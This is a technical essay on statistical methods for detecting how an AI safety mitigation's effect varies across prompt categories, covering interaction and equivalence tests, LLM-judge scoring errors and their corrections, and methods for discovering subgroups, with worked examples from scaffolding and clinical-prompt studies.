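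The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a similar example in a blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. One experiment finds an effect of 25 and another finds an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is not, at 15 with a standard error of 14.1. In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), he shows that the estimates from two identical experiments do not differ significantly even when their p-values are 0.005 and 0.2. The estimates are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, and the difference between them is only about 1.1 times its standard error.

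An interaction test divides the difference between two effects by the standard error of that difference. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting clinical trials, recommends using an interaction test for subgroups and reporting the difference with a confidence interval, not just a p-value. It cites a survey of 50 trial reports. Of the 35 that included subgroup analyses, only 42% used an interaction test.

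A researcher can use a single test to check for any differences among 20 categories. The researcher subtracts the average effect from each category's effect, divides by that category's standard error, squares the result, and adds up the 20 squares. The average should give more weight to categories with smaller standard errors. If the true effects were all equal, the total would average about 19 and would exceed 30 about one time in 20. In the arrangement with effects of 8 points in 18 categories and −22 in the other two, the total is about 42, and the p-value is about 0.002. Because the test doesn't involve picking out the most extreme categories, it needs no correction for multiple tests, but it doesn't identify which categories differ.

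### How many prompts a comparison needs

Interaction tests need far more data than tests of the average effect. Suppose n prompts are split into halves, such as English and other languages, and the paired differences have standard deviation σ. The average effect has a standard error of σ/√n. Each half has n/2 prompts, so the standard error of its effect is √2 times as large, and the difference between the halves has a standard error of 2σ/√n.

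Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a difference between the halves as large as the average effect takes four times as many prompts as detecting the average effect itself. A difference half that size takes 16 times as many, because the standard error must also be half as large. For a category that makes up a share p of the prompts, the multiplier for a difference as large as the average effect is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 for a category with half of the prompts and about 21 for one with 5%.

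The table applies this to the invented test, assuming independent prompts and an 80% chance of a significant result.

| What the researcher wants to detect | Prompts needed in total |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 5 points | 589 |
| A 5-point difference between halves (7.5 and 2.5) | 2,355 |
| A 2.5-point difference between halves (6.25 and 3.75) | 9,419 |
| A 5-point difference between one category in 20 and the rest | 12,393 |

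Gelman derives the same multipliers for experiments with separate treatment groups in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). He calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* includes a table of sample sizes with the same pattern. For a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, a trial needs 664 participants to detect an interaction twice as large, 2,656 for one the same size and 10,624 for one half as large. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) notes that researchers commonly choose a sample size to suit the main effect and then report smaller effects from the same study.

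The figure of 16 assumes that the effect varies only mildly. Gelman considers this a reasonable starting point when a treatment has broadly the same effect on everyone, but notes that no extra participants are needed when the effect is 40 in one group and 0 in the other. A mitigation that backfires can produce an even larger contrast. The gap between 8 points and −22 is six times the average effect, and with 2,000 prompts it is more than six standard errors from zero. A test of ordinary size can therefore find a serious reversal in a category named beforehand, but it will usually miss a modest difference.

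### Points, proportions and odds

In the earlier example of fraud and weapons prompts, the choice of scale changed how far apart the two effects seemed. It can also change which effect is larger. Suppose a mitigation lowers the unsafe rate from 40% to 20% on fraud prompts and from 10% to 4% on weapons prompts. The odds of an unsafe answer are its probability divided by the probability of a safe one.

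| Measure | Fraud | Weapons | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in unsafe answers, in points | 20 | 6 | Fraud |
| Fall in unsafe answers, as a proportion | 50% | 60% | Weapons |
| Rise in safe answers, as a proportion | 33% | 7% | Fraud |
| Odds with the mitigation divided by odds without | 0.375 | 0.375 | Neither |

All four rows describe the same answers. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* warns that having several measures complicates any discussion of interactions when outcomes are yes-or-no. The choice of measure matters because logistic regression, a common method for such outcomes, compares odds. It would find no interaction here, however many prompts the researcher added, even though the mitigation prevents 200 unsafe answers per 1,000 fraud prompts and 60 per 1,000 weapons prompts. The difference in points is usually the most helpful measure for deciding where to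 use a mitigation, because it shows how many unsafe answers the mitigation prevents.

### Effects in opposite directions

If a mitigation helps in one category and harms in another, the effects have opposite signs on every scale in the table. Statisticians call this a qualitative interaction. If the effects differ only in size, they call it a quantitative interaction. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* also uses the term "qualitative interaction" for cases where the treatment has no effect in a subgroup.

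An ordinary interaction test can't tell whether a mitigation helps some categories and harms others or only helps some more than others, because effects of 20 and 6 points differ by as much as effects of 7 and −7. In 1985, Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for effects in opposite directions. Its null hypothesis is that the effects in all groups have the same sign, as *Sex differences in cancer mechanisms* explains for women and men. To apply the test to prompts, the researcher divides each category's effect by its standard error and squares the result. The researcher then adds up the squares for categories that improved, separately adds up those for categories that got worse, and uses the smaller sum as the test statistic.

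With two categories, the statistic must exceed 2.71 for a p-value below 0.05, so the two effects must have opposite signs and each lie at least 1.65 standard errors from zero. The threshold rises with the number of categories. In the arrangement with 18 effects of 8 points and two of −22, the sums are 75 and 23.5, and the p-value is about 0.01, compared with 0.002 from the ordinary test. A category where 8 prompts improved and 11 got worse would add only 0.5 to the sum for harm.

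According to *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*, both this test and an alternative, the range test, which uses only the largest and smallest standardised effects, are biased and not very powerful. Failing to find opposite signs is therefore weak evidence that a mitigation is harmless in every prompt category.

### Showing that an effect is small

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that the effect is close to zero, but an equivalence test can. The researcher chooses in advance a margin within which an effect would be too small to matter, such as 2 points either way, and then tests whether the true effect is above −2 and whether it is below 2. If each test has a 5% error rate, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

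A category of 100 prompts is far too small to show that an effect is within 2 points of zero, because its 90% interval in the invented test extends 7 points either side of the estimate. If the true effect were zero and 19% of labels still changed, the category would need about 4,070 prompts for an 80% chance that the interval fits within those 2 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence margins fixed in advance and runs its procedure on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

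### Opposite movements in *Safety Under Scaffolding*

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is a large study of scaffolds that used preregistration, interaction tests and equivalence tests. A scaffold is software around a model that controls which prompts it receives and what happens to its answers. Its main purpose is to help the model do a task, so it is a change in how developers deploy a model rather than a mitigation. But the study has the same design as a test of a mitigation, because each model answers the same questions with and without the scaffold. In both cases, an average can hide effects in opposite directions.

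Before collecting data, Gringras publicly registered his hypotheses, scoring rules and a 2-point equivalence margin on the Open Science Framework. He tested six models on 2,617 questions: 800 from BBQ, which tests for social bias; 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions; 500 on refusals, from XSTest and OR-Bench; and 500 on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct lets a model reason in steps and call simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes a draft answer. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately, and combines the results.

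After exclusions, the study had 60,112 scored answers. Most of the excluded answers were 2,000 sycophancy answers from the wrong version of Gemini. Gringras also reports where he departed from his plan. He added a sixth model, changed the main regression, and added the sycophancy questions in an addendum after realizing that the original ones did not test a safety property.

Across all models and questions, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points. Their 90% intervals (−1.19 to −0.30 and −1.37 to −0.28, respectively) were within the 2-point margin. Both effects were also statistically significant, because a study this large can detect an effect that is too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

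The multi-agent scaffold has a small average effect, but it greatly reduces accuracy on one kind of question. Some BBQ passages contain the answer, while for the rest the correct response is that nobody can tell. With the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when the passage lacked the answer but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained it. Anyone could have sorted the questions this way before the test. When Gringras ran the equivalence test separately for each scaffold on each of the four question sets, only 4 of the 12 combinations passed.

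Results also differed between models. The table shows the percentage of answers to the sycophancy questions in which the model did not give in to the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
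| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

The average change of 0.4 points is close to zero because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Chance is not a plausible explanation for these changes. Even if we treat the direct and map-reduce answers as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard errors are about 3.1 points for Opus 4.6 and 2.5 for Llama 4, and both changes are still more than five standard errors from zero. The interaction test across the five models gave a p-value below 10⁻³². That test compares odds, but the two changes would have opposite signs on any scale. A developer who relied on the average would expect map-reduce to make no difference to Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 gave in to the user far more often with map-reduce.

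Gringras then looked for an explanation in the subquestions that map-reduce generated, some of which repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. When the subquestions left these details out, 241 answers stopped being sycophantic and 176 became sycophantic. When they included them, 95 answers stopped being sycophantic and 154 became sycophantic. McNemar's test gives p-values of 0.0017 for the net decrease and 0.00024 for the net increase, but it doesn't account for all five models seeing the same questions. The split is also not a prompt category, because a question can only be assigned to a group after the scaffold has run. Gringras treats the analysis as exploratory and does not claim that the repeated details caused the sycophancy.

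Some of the loss under map-reduce probably occurred because the scaffold usually left out the multiple-choice options when it passed on parts of a question. Restoring the options on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss in four models and none in Llama 4. Gringras did not run this check on the sycophancy questions. He also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, but the overall loss under map-reduce was still 5.6 points without that model's answers.

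## Scoring errors that look like category effects

The calculations so far treat the judge's labels as correct. But the judge's mistakes can distort the measured effect in each category, and we can calculate by how much.

### How a judge's mistakes shrink an effect

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of unsafe answers that the judge labels unsafe, and specificity (Sp) is the share of safe answers that it labels safe. If the true unsafe rate is p, the judge correctly flags Se × p of all answers and wrongly flags (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) of them. The observed unsafe rate is therefore

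Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) = (Se + Sp − 1) × p + (1 − Sp)

If the judge is equally accurate with and without the mitigation, the final term cancels when the researcher subtracts one rate from the other. The observed effect is then the true effect multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. This multiplier, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random.

Suppose a mitigation lowers the true unsafe rate from 30% to 20% in each of two categories, but the judge is less accurate in one of them.

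| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Observed unsafe rate without the mitigation | 30.5% | 35% |
| Observed unsafe rate with it | 22% | 30% |
| Observed effect | 8.5 points | 5 points |
| True effect | 10 points | 10 points |

The 3.5-point gap is false heterogeneity, and collecting more prompts makes it look more convincing. With 100 prompts per category, sampling noise would usually hide it. With 10,000 per category and 19% of labels changing, as in the invented test, the gap would be more than five standard errors from zero. An interaction test would then be highly significant, even though the mitigation works equally well in both categories.

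If a judge of this kind does better than guessing and has the same error rates in both conditions, a helpful mitigation will still look helpful on average, and a useless one will show an average effect of zero. A significant effect within one category is therefore still good evidence that the mitigation works there, but a difference between categories may come from scoring errors.

There is some evidence that certain categories are harder for judges to score. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six judges on about 350 safety prompts in six languages and found them less consistent on subjective criteria and nuanced kinds of harm. It had no correct labels to check the judges against. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to check four judges on answers to 100 harmful requests, and found that accuracy varied with the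 topic, the model and the attack method. On requests sent without an attack, one judge correctly judged 45% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% from a larger Gemma model.

Those accuracies are low partly because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to label. It also means the study can't show how many unsafe answers that judge missed.

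### When the mitigation changes the judge's accuracy

A mitigation can also change how answers are written, and so how accurately the judge labels them. Using the subscript 0 for answers without the mitigation and 1 for answers with it, the observed effect becomes

J₀p₀ − J₁p₁ + (Sp₁ − Sp₀)

The final part doesn't depend on the true unsafe rates. If no answer is unsafe in either condition, but specificity rises from 0.80 to 0.95 because the mitigation makes answers sound more cautious, the mitigation will appear to prevent 15 unsafe answers per 100. The error can also reverse a real effect. In category A, if specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.80 under the mitigation, the observed unsafe rate would rise from 30.5% to 34%, so a true 10-point improvement would look like a 3.5-point harm.

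A judge can have the same overall accuracy in both conditions and still create a false difference between them, so checking overall accuracy isn't enough. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems both answer unsafely half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. The judge gives the first system an unsafe rate of 46% and the second 60%. Those figures imply that it catches 76% of the first system's unsafe answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

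Changes in style affect real judges. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote answers as stories, which made almost no difference to how people labelled them. But the share of unsafe answers missed rose by 24 percentage points for the HarmBench judge, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. A mitigation that made a model answer in a more literary style would therefore look safer than it was.

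Apologies can have a similar effect, and safety mitigations often produce them. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), 11 judges chose the safer of two answers. Adding an apologetic opening without changing the content shifted nine judges' preferences by more than 2 points. One judge, Command R, moved 8 points against the apologetic answer.

A judge can agree with people on most answers overall and still be badly wrong in one condition. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that its main judge agreed with people on 94.8% of 97 answers. In one experiment, the control condition removed a random direction from a model's activations, and the judge's labels gave an unsafe rate of 32.3%. People checked 17 answers from that condition and found one unsafe, or 5.9%. Seventeen answers are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large enough to matter when researchers subtract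 the control's unsafe rate to measure an effect.

### A safety prompt for clinical models

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) measures how much one mitigation's apparent effect depends on the judge. The mitigation is a prompt that tells a model to list the available and missing evidence, decide whether there is enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if there isn't. The paper compares it with a standard prompt that asks for an accurate and safe answer.

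The main outcome was unsafe overconfidence, roughly, giving a definite diagnosis, treatment or plan when the information is insufficient or contradictory. Four models each answered the same 300 medical questions with both prompts, giving 1,200 pairs of answers. With GPT-5.4-nano as the main judge, unsafe overconfidence fell from 49.3% to 24.7%, a drop of 24.7 points (95% interval 21.8 to 27.7). The label improved in 348 pairs and got worse in 52.

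| Model | Standard prompt | Evidence prompt | Fall in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | 43.0 (37.0 to 49.0) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | 30.0 (24.0 to 36.3) |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | 19.3 (13.3 to 25.3) |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 (2.0 to 10.7) |

An interaction test rejected the idea that the effect was the same in all four models (p < 0.001). Afrasyab also divided the pairs by what had been done to the question:

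| Type of question | Pairs | Standard prompt | Evidence prompt | Fall in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical details removed | 572 | 46.5% | 14.9% | 31.6 (27.4 to 35.7) |
| Test results missing | 176 | 54.5% | 26.7% | 27.8 (19.9 to 36.4) |
| Context uncertain | 204 | 34.3% | 15.2% | 19.1 (13.2 to 25.5) |
| Reworded | 84 | 65.5% | 46.4% | 19.0 (6.0 to 32.1) |
| Complete information | 164 | 64.0% | 57.3% | 6.7 (−1.8 to 15.2) |

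There were 13 tests, including those for the overall result and three source datasets. After the Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections, which account for running many tests, every effect was significant except the one on complete cases. These corrections address chance findings, but they don't correct for mistakes by the judge, which was the same in all 13 tests.

Afrasyab concludes that the prompt works mainly when information is missing. The best support comes from comparing questions with missing test results to questions with complete information, because both types came from the same dataset, while the other types mostly came from different ones. The prompt's effects on these two types differ by 21 points, about 3.5 standard errors if we treat the pairs as independent.

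Under the standard prompt, the judge flagged 64% of answers to complete cases as unsafe overconfidence. That label requires insufficient or contradictory information, so it should be rare in these cases. In a larger set of complete cases, models using the same prompt gave the correct diagnosis 80.3% of the time. Many of the flags were probably false, although some cases described as complete may have lacked information a doctor would want.

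### What the second judge and the doctors found

A second judge from a different company, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same 1,200 pairs and found a fall of only 13.1 points. The two judges agreed on 67% of the 3,534 answers they both scored, which included some from a further experiment. The main judge flagged 1,147 answers that Sonnet labelled safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times. The main judge's unsafe rate was 54 points higher than Sonnet's for Gemini but less than 5 points higher for Grok, so the disagreement varied between models.

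In the further experiment, each case contained one finding that contradicted the rest. The evidence prompt appeared to make Gemini worse under the main judge's labels but better under Sonnet's, so Afrasyab does not treat the result as a real backfire.

Three doctors then reviewed answers without knowing which model or prompt had produced them, or how either judge had labelled them. They worked through three sets:

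- The first had 120 answers, balanced across models and prompts. The doctors' majority found 6.7% unsafe, while the main judge flagged 44%.
- The second had 90 answers and included many on which the judges disagreed. Afrasyab excluded one doctor's ratings, which called 87.8% of the answers unsafe and used almost identical explanations for 79 of them. The other two sided with Sonnet on all 46 disagreements that they could assess.
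- The third had 72 answers, chosen to include more unsafe ones by using incomplete questions and, in some cases, a prompt that forced a definite answer. The doctors could assess 66 of them.

The specificity of 0.55 in the paper's abstract comes from the third set. In that set, the judge flagged all 6 answers that most doctors considered unsafe, a sensitivity of 1.00 (95% interval 0.61 to 1.00), but it also flagged 45% of the safe ones. In the first set, the reported rates imply a specificity of about 0.60.

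The judge's estimated specificity of 0.55 cannot apply to the answers written under the evidence prompt in the main test. With that specificity and a sensitivity of 1.00, the judge would flag 45% of answers if none were unsafe, and more if some were. It flagged 24.7%. Even a specificity of 0.67, the top of the interval, would mean flagging at least 33%. The judge must therefore have had a specificity of at least 0.75 on those answers.

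One possible reason is that the third set included answers from the prompt that forced a definite response, and the judge flagged those answers especially often. Another is that the judge wrongly flags fewer answers written under the evidence prompt. If so, part of the 24.7-point fall comes from a change in the judge's accuracy.

The first set also suggests that the true effect was smaller. If 6.7% of all answers in the main test were unsafe, and each prompt produced half of the answers, the evidence prompt could have lowered the unsafe rate by at most about 13 points, from 13.4% to zero. This limit is rough because the 6.7% is based on only about 8 unsafe answers, but it is a reason to doubt that the evidence prompt prevented 25 unsafe answers per 100.

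### Changes in format and changes in behaviour

The evidence prompt makes a model put its answer under four headings, such as "EVIDENCE MISSING". If the judge simply rewarded these headings, the measured effect would not reflect what the answers recommended. To check, Afrasyab wrote two control prompts with the same headings. The neutral one asked whether the information was sufficient and then asked for an answer, without telling the model to hold back. The other told the model to commit to a definite answer. Each prompt produced 480 answers:

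| Prompt | Unsafe overconfidence |
|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7% |
| Same headings, neutral instruction | 37.7% |
| Same headings, instruction to hold back (the mitigation) | 22.9% |
| Same headings, instruction to commit | 79.8% |

The headings and the question about sufficiency lowered the rate by 9.0 points, and the instruction to hold back lowered it by another 14.8. The rate ranged from 23% to 80% across answers with identical headings, so the headings alone can't explain the result.

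These controls do not show that the judge was equally accurate on all four kinds of answer. An instruction to hold back also makes the wording more cautious, which might lead the judge to label a safe answer correctly more often. Afrasyab acknowledges that such a bias could distort the split between the two components.

The evidence prompt raised the share of answers asking for missing information from 10.6% to 63.8%, by the main judge's count. But asking for more information doesn't prevent an unsafe answer if the model's original answer was already safe.

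It can also hold back when it should answer. On 330 pairs with complete information, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, while answers that declined to give a diagnosis rose from 12.7% to 46.4%. Correct diagnoses fell by 2 points for GPT-5.5, 7 for Claude Opus 4.8, 10 for Grok 4.3 and 58 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If each model had equal weight, the average drop would be about 19 points instead of 30, so at least 40% of the pairs must have come from Gemini. Afrasyab calls Gemini's safety gain small, although it was the second largest of the four by the main judge's scores. A single language model scored the diagnoses, and no doctor has checked those scores.

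### Human labels for each category and condition

The most direct remedy is to have people label some answers in every category, both with and without the mitigation, and calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each group. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge accuracy separately for each system and attack, and the same reasoning applies to categories. The labellers should not know which condition an answer came from.

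This takes many labels. With 50 safe answers in a group, an estimated specificity of 0.80 has a standard error of 5.7 points. Labelling 50 safe and 50 unsafe answers in each of 20 categories under two conditions would take 4,000 labels, if the researcher could find enough unsafe answers. In a group where 5% of answers are unsafe, finding 50 unsafe ones takes about 1,000 labels.

Labelling only the answers that the judge flagged takes less work, but it misses any unsafe answers that the judge didn't flag. A researcher can label a larger share of flagged answers than unflagged ones and correct for the difference by weighting, as long as the labelled unflagged answers are a random sample.

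Human labels can also disagree. In the clinical study's third set, two doctors agreed almost perfectly, while the third differed from them more often. An ambiguous definition can cause disagreement even if everyone applies their own reading of it correctly. In one place, Afrasyab's paper defines unsafe overconfidence as neither stating uncertainty nor asking for missing information, but elsewhere the wording suggests that either omission is enough.

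### Second judges and control prompts

Adding a second judge takes little more than computing time and quickly shows whether a result depends on the choice of judge, though not which judge is right. In the clinical study, the doctors sided with Sonnet about false alarms, but the third set contained only one unsafe answer that Sonnet had scored, so nobody knows how many unsafe answers it misses.

Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges were almost unanimous on several requests but consistently disagreed with the human labels. The researchers built a smaller test set from the 41 requests that judges labelled most accurately, which raised average accuracy to 70%. In a subgroup analysis, selecting requests this way could remove the categories that judges label least accurately, leaving the mitigation's effect there unknown.

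Control prompts are useful when a mitigation adds a recognizable format, because the researcher can keep the format and change the instruction. They can't separate cautious behaviour from cautious wording when the same instruction produces both. Each control also needs its own full set of answers and labels.

### Correcting an estimate with a labelled sample

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, a researcher can turn the first formula around and solve for the true rate:

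p = (observed rate − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978. For category B in the example, it gives (0.35 − 0.20) / 0.50, or 30%, which is the correct rate. For the clinical study's evidence prompt, a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.55 would give an impossible estimate of −37% for the true rate.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) calculate confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In one of their examples, the judge correctly grades 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Even with unlimited judged answers, the researcher needs about 200 human labels to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points for a single rate. Estimating each rate that precisely for two conditions in 20 categories would take about 8,000 labels.

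Using the same error rates in both conditions saves labels, but it can make a comparison less accurate than the raw labels would. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example comparing two models on a set of biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch in error rates. The same problem would arise when comparing one model's answers before and after a mitigation.

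Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels instead. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains, it combines a small labelled sample with predictions for a much larger unlabelled one. To use it for a category effect, a researcher draws a random sample of prompts from the category and has people label both answers to each. The estimate is

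human effect in the sample + λ × (judge's effect in the whole category − judge's effect in the sample)

where λ controls how much weight the judge gets. Suppose a category has 5,000 prompts and the judge finds an effect of 5 points. On a random sample of 250 prompts, people find 11 points and the judge finds 6. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 11 + (5 − 6), or 10 points. The judge can be wrong in different ways in the two conditions without biasing the result, because people have labelled answers from both.

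A newer version, PPI++, sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If human and judge differences have a correlation of 0.7 and the labelled sample is a small part of the category, the variance falls by nearly half. In this example, that would reduce the standard error from about 2.7 points with human labels alone to about 2.0. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance would fall by only 9%. If the judge's labels were no better than guesses, λ would fall towards zero and the estimate would use only the human labels.

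The method therefore needs fewer labels, but it still needs some. The example requires 500 labelled answers for one category, or 10,000 for 20 categories of the same size. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tested the method for ranking models, using human-verified labels for 5% of the questions. On three test sets, between 89% and 95% of the intervals contained the true value. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma ahead, but its interval of 6 to 24 points still did not contain the true difference of 4.8.

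Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction to prediction-powered inference because it remains valid when the labelled sample has a different mix of correct and incorrect answers from the test set, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference allows those rates to differ between conditions, but the labelled prompts must represent the category, which can be achieved by drawing them at random from each category.

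Most versions of prediction-powered inference also assume that researchers choose what to label without looking at earlier results. A researcher who requests human labels only for the categories that look most surprising breaks that assumption. Recent extensions allow this, but it is simpler to draw the labelled sample from every category before looking at any of the effects.

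## How to search for the categories in which the effect differs

A mitigation may fail on a kind of prompt that nobody thought to list, so researchers also use algorithms and language models to propose categories. These searches all start from features of the prompts, such as topic, language, length or apparent intent, and many also use the paired differences.

### Sorting prompts without looking at the answers

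The rule that defines a category must use only the prompt, because sorting prompts by their outcomes can make a mitigation appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering unsafely each time it gets a prompt, with or without the mitigation. A researcher defines a category as the prompts that the model answered unsafely without the mitigation. With the mitigation, the model answers about 30% of these prompts unsafely, so the mitigation appears to lower the unsafe rate from 100% to 30%. On all the other prompts, it appears to raise the rate from 0% to 30%.

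The invented test of 2,000 prompts has the same problem. The 600 prompts that got an unsafe answer without the mitigation show an effect of 40 points, and the other 1,400 show an effect of −10, even if the true effect is 5 points for every kind of prompt.

Sorting prompts by the model's answer under the mitigation is just as misleading. If refusals count as safe, a prompt that the model refuses under the mitigation can't have a negative paired difference, so the mitigation can never appear harmful in the category "prompts that the model refused". A developer also couldn't use this category to decide where to switch the mitigation on, because nobody knows whether a new prompt belongs to it until the model has answered with the mitigation on.

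Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, define subgroups using only features that the treatment cannot affect, which excludes any feature of the answers given under a mitigation. When each prompt is answered both with and without the mitigation, the researcher must also exclude features of the answer without it, because that answer is used to calculate the difference between the two.

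The risk of an unsafe answer without the mitigation is worth studying because it limits how much the mitigation can help. A researcher can run the unmitigated model several extra times on each prompt, use those answers only to group the prompts by risk, and calculate the effect from separate runs. If the mitigation does nothing, the average effect in every group will then be about zero. The researcher could also train a classifier to predict the risk from the prompt's text alone.

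### Lists of harms

The simplest source of categories is a harm taxonomy, a fixed list of harms with definitions. People or a classifier assign each prompt to a category, and the researcher calculates the effect in each one. Because the categories exist before the test, researchers can name in advance those where they expect the effect to differ, and they can compare results between tests.

A heading can be too broad, like "illicit", which covered two thirds of the prompts in OpenAI's study of safe completions. Headings can also overlap. An Anthropic memo about a 2022 study of red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, includes a chart of attacks by topic. The chart's labels include "crime", "theft" and "identity theft", and "violence" appears twice. A researcher who uses labels like these needs a rule for prompts that fit several.

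Most harm lists also sort prompts by topic and so can miss effects that depend on something else. Suppose a mitigation has an effect of −22 points on requests framed as fiction and 8 points on all others, and a tenth of the prompts in every topic are framed as fiction. The effect is then 5 points in every topic, so a table of results by topic would not show the serious harm on fiction prompts.

### Clusters of similar prompts

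Clustering finds groups of prompts without a predefined list of categories. A language model first turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar values. An algorithm then groups prompts whose embeddings are close together, and another language model names each group based on a sample of its prompts. This requires only the text of the prompts, so the researcher can form the clusters before anyone looks at the outcomes.

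In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a program of this kind, BERTopic, among several ways to find features of a text that predict an outcome. In one test, the methods had to recover five known topics from Wikipedia articles. BERTopic did fairly well, but it produced redundant groups about state highways and missed historical battles entirely.

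Clusters tend to follow whatever makes the embeddings differ most, which is often the prompts' subject and may have nothing to do with the mitigation. A cluster's name only summarizes its contents, so a cluster named "medical questions" might include questions about sick pets and leave out some about human patients. The researcher can use the clustering program to assign new prompts, or relabel every prompt by whether it fits the name and recalculate the effect. These methods define different categories, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

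### Rules built from simple features

A researcher can also list every simple rule that a set of features allows. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, describe this approach for clinical trials, where one version is called forest search. They take two numerical features and cut each at its mean, median and two quartiles. Each of the eight cuts gives two conditions, such as "at most 200 words" and "more than 200 words", for a total of 16. Used alone or in pairs, these conditions give up to 136 candidate categories (16 + 120). They then drop combinations that are empty or too small.

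For prompts, a candidate category might be "more than 200 words and mostly computer code". Anyone can apply this rule by measuring the prompt. Features such as intent are harder to measure because a person or a language model has to judge them. The judge should see only the prompt, since knowing that the model gave a dangerous answer could make the request seem more malicious.

The main difficulty is that the list of candidates grows quickly. Ten features with four cuts each give 80 conditions, two per cut. These make up to 3,240 rules of one or two conditions, or 85,400 if a rule can combine three. Categories also shrink as conditions are added. If two unrelated conditions each hold for 20% of prompts, both hold for only about 4%, or 80 of the 2,000 prompts in the invented test. Many candidates contain nearly the same prompts, so one chance result can appear under dozens of rules.

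### Trees that split where the effect differs

An algorithm can avoid checking every combination by using the measured effects to decide where to look. The quantity it tries to estimate is the conditional average effect, which is the average effect among prompts with the same features. If D is a prompt's paired difference and X is its list of features, the conditional average effect is

τ(x) = E[D | X = x]

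where E denotes the average over the population. With many features, hardly any two prompts in a test have exactly the same x. A causal tree therefore pools prompts into groups and uses one estimate of τ for each group.

The algorithm starts with all the prompts and tries every way of dividing them in two by a single feature. It keeps the best division, then repeats the process within each part until the groups become too small or no division improves the score enough. Each final group, called a leaf, has a readable rule, such as "fiction, not in English, more than 200 words".

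The score rewards groups whose effects are far apart. *Learning Triggers for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2019), which follows Athey and Imbens, scores each group as

N × τ̂²

where N is the number of prompts in the group and τ̂ is its estimated effect. The algorithm adds up the scores of the groups and picks the split that raises the total most. The table applies this rule to half of the invented test, 1,000 prompts with an average effect of 5 points (0.05).

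| Split | Effects in points | Total score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.5 | |
| 500 and 500 prompts | 6 and 4 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| 900 and 100 prompts | 8 and −22 | 10.6 | 8.1 |

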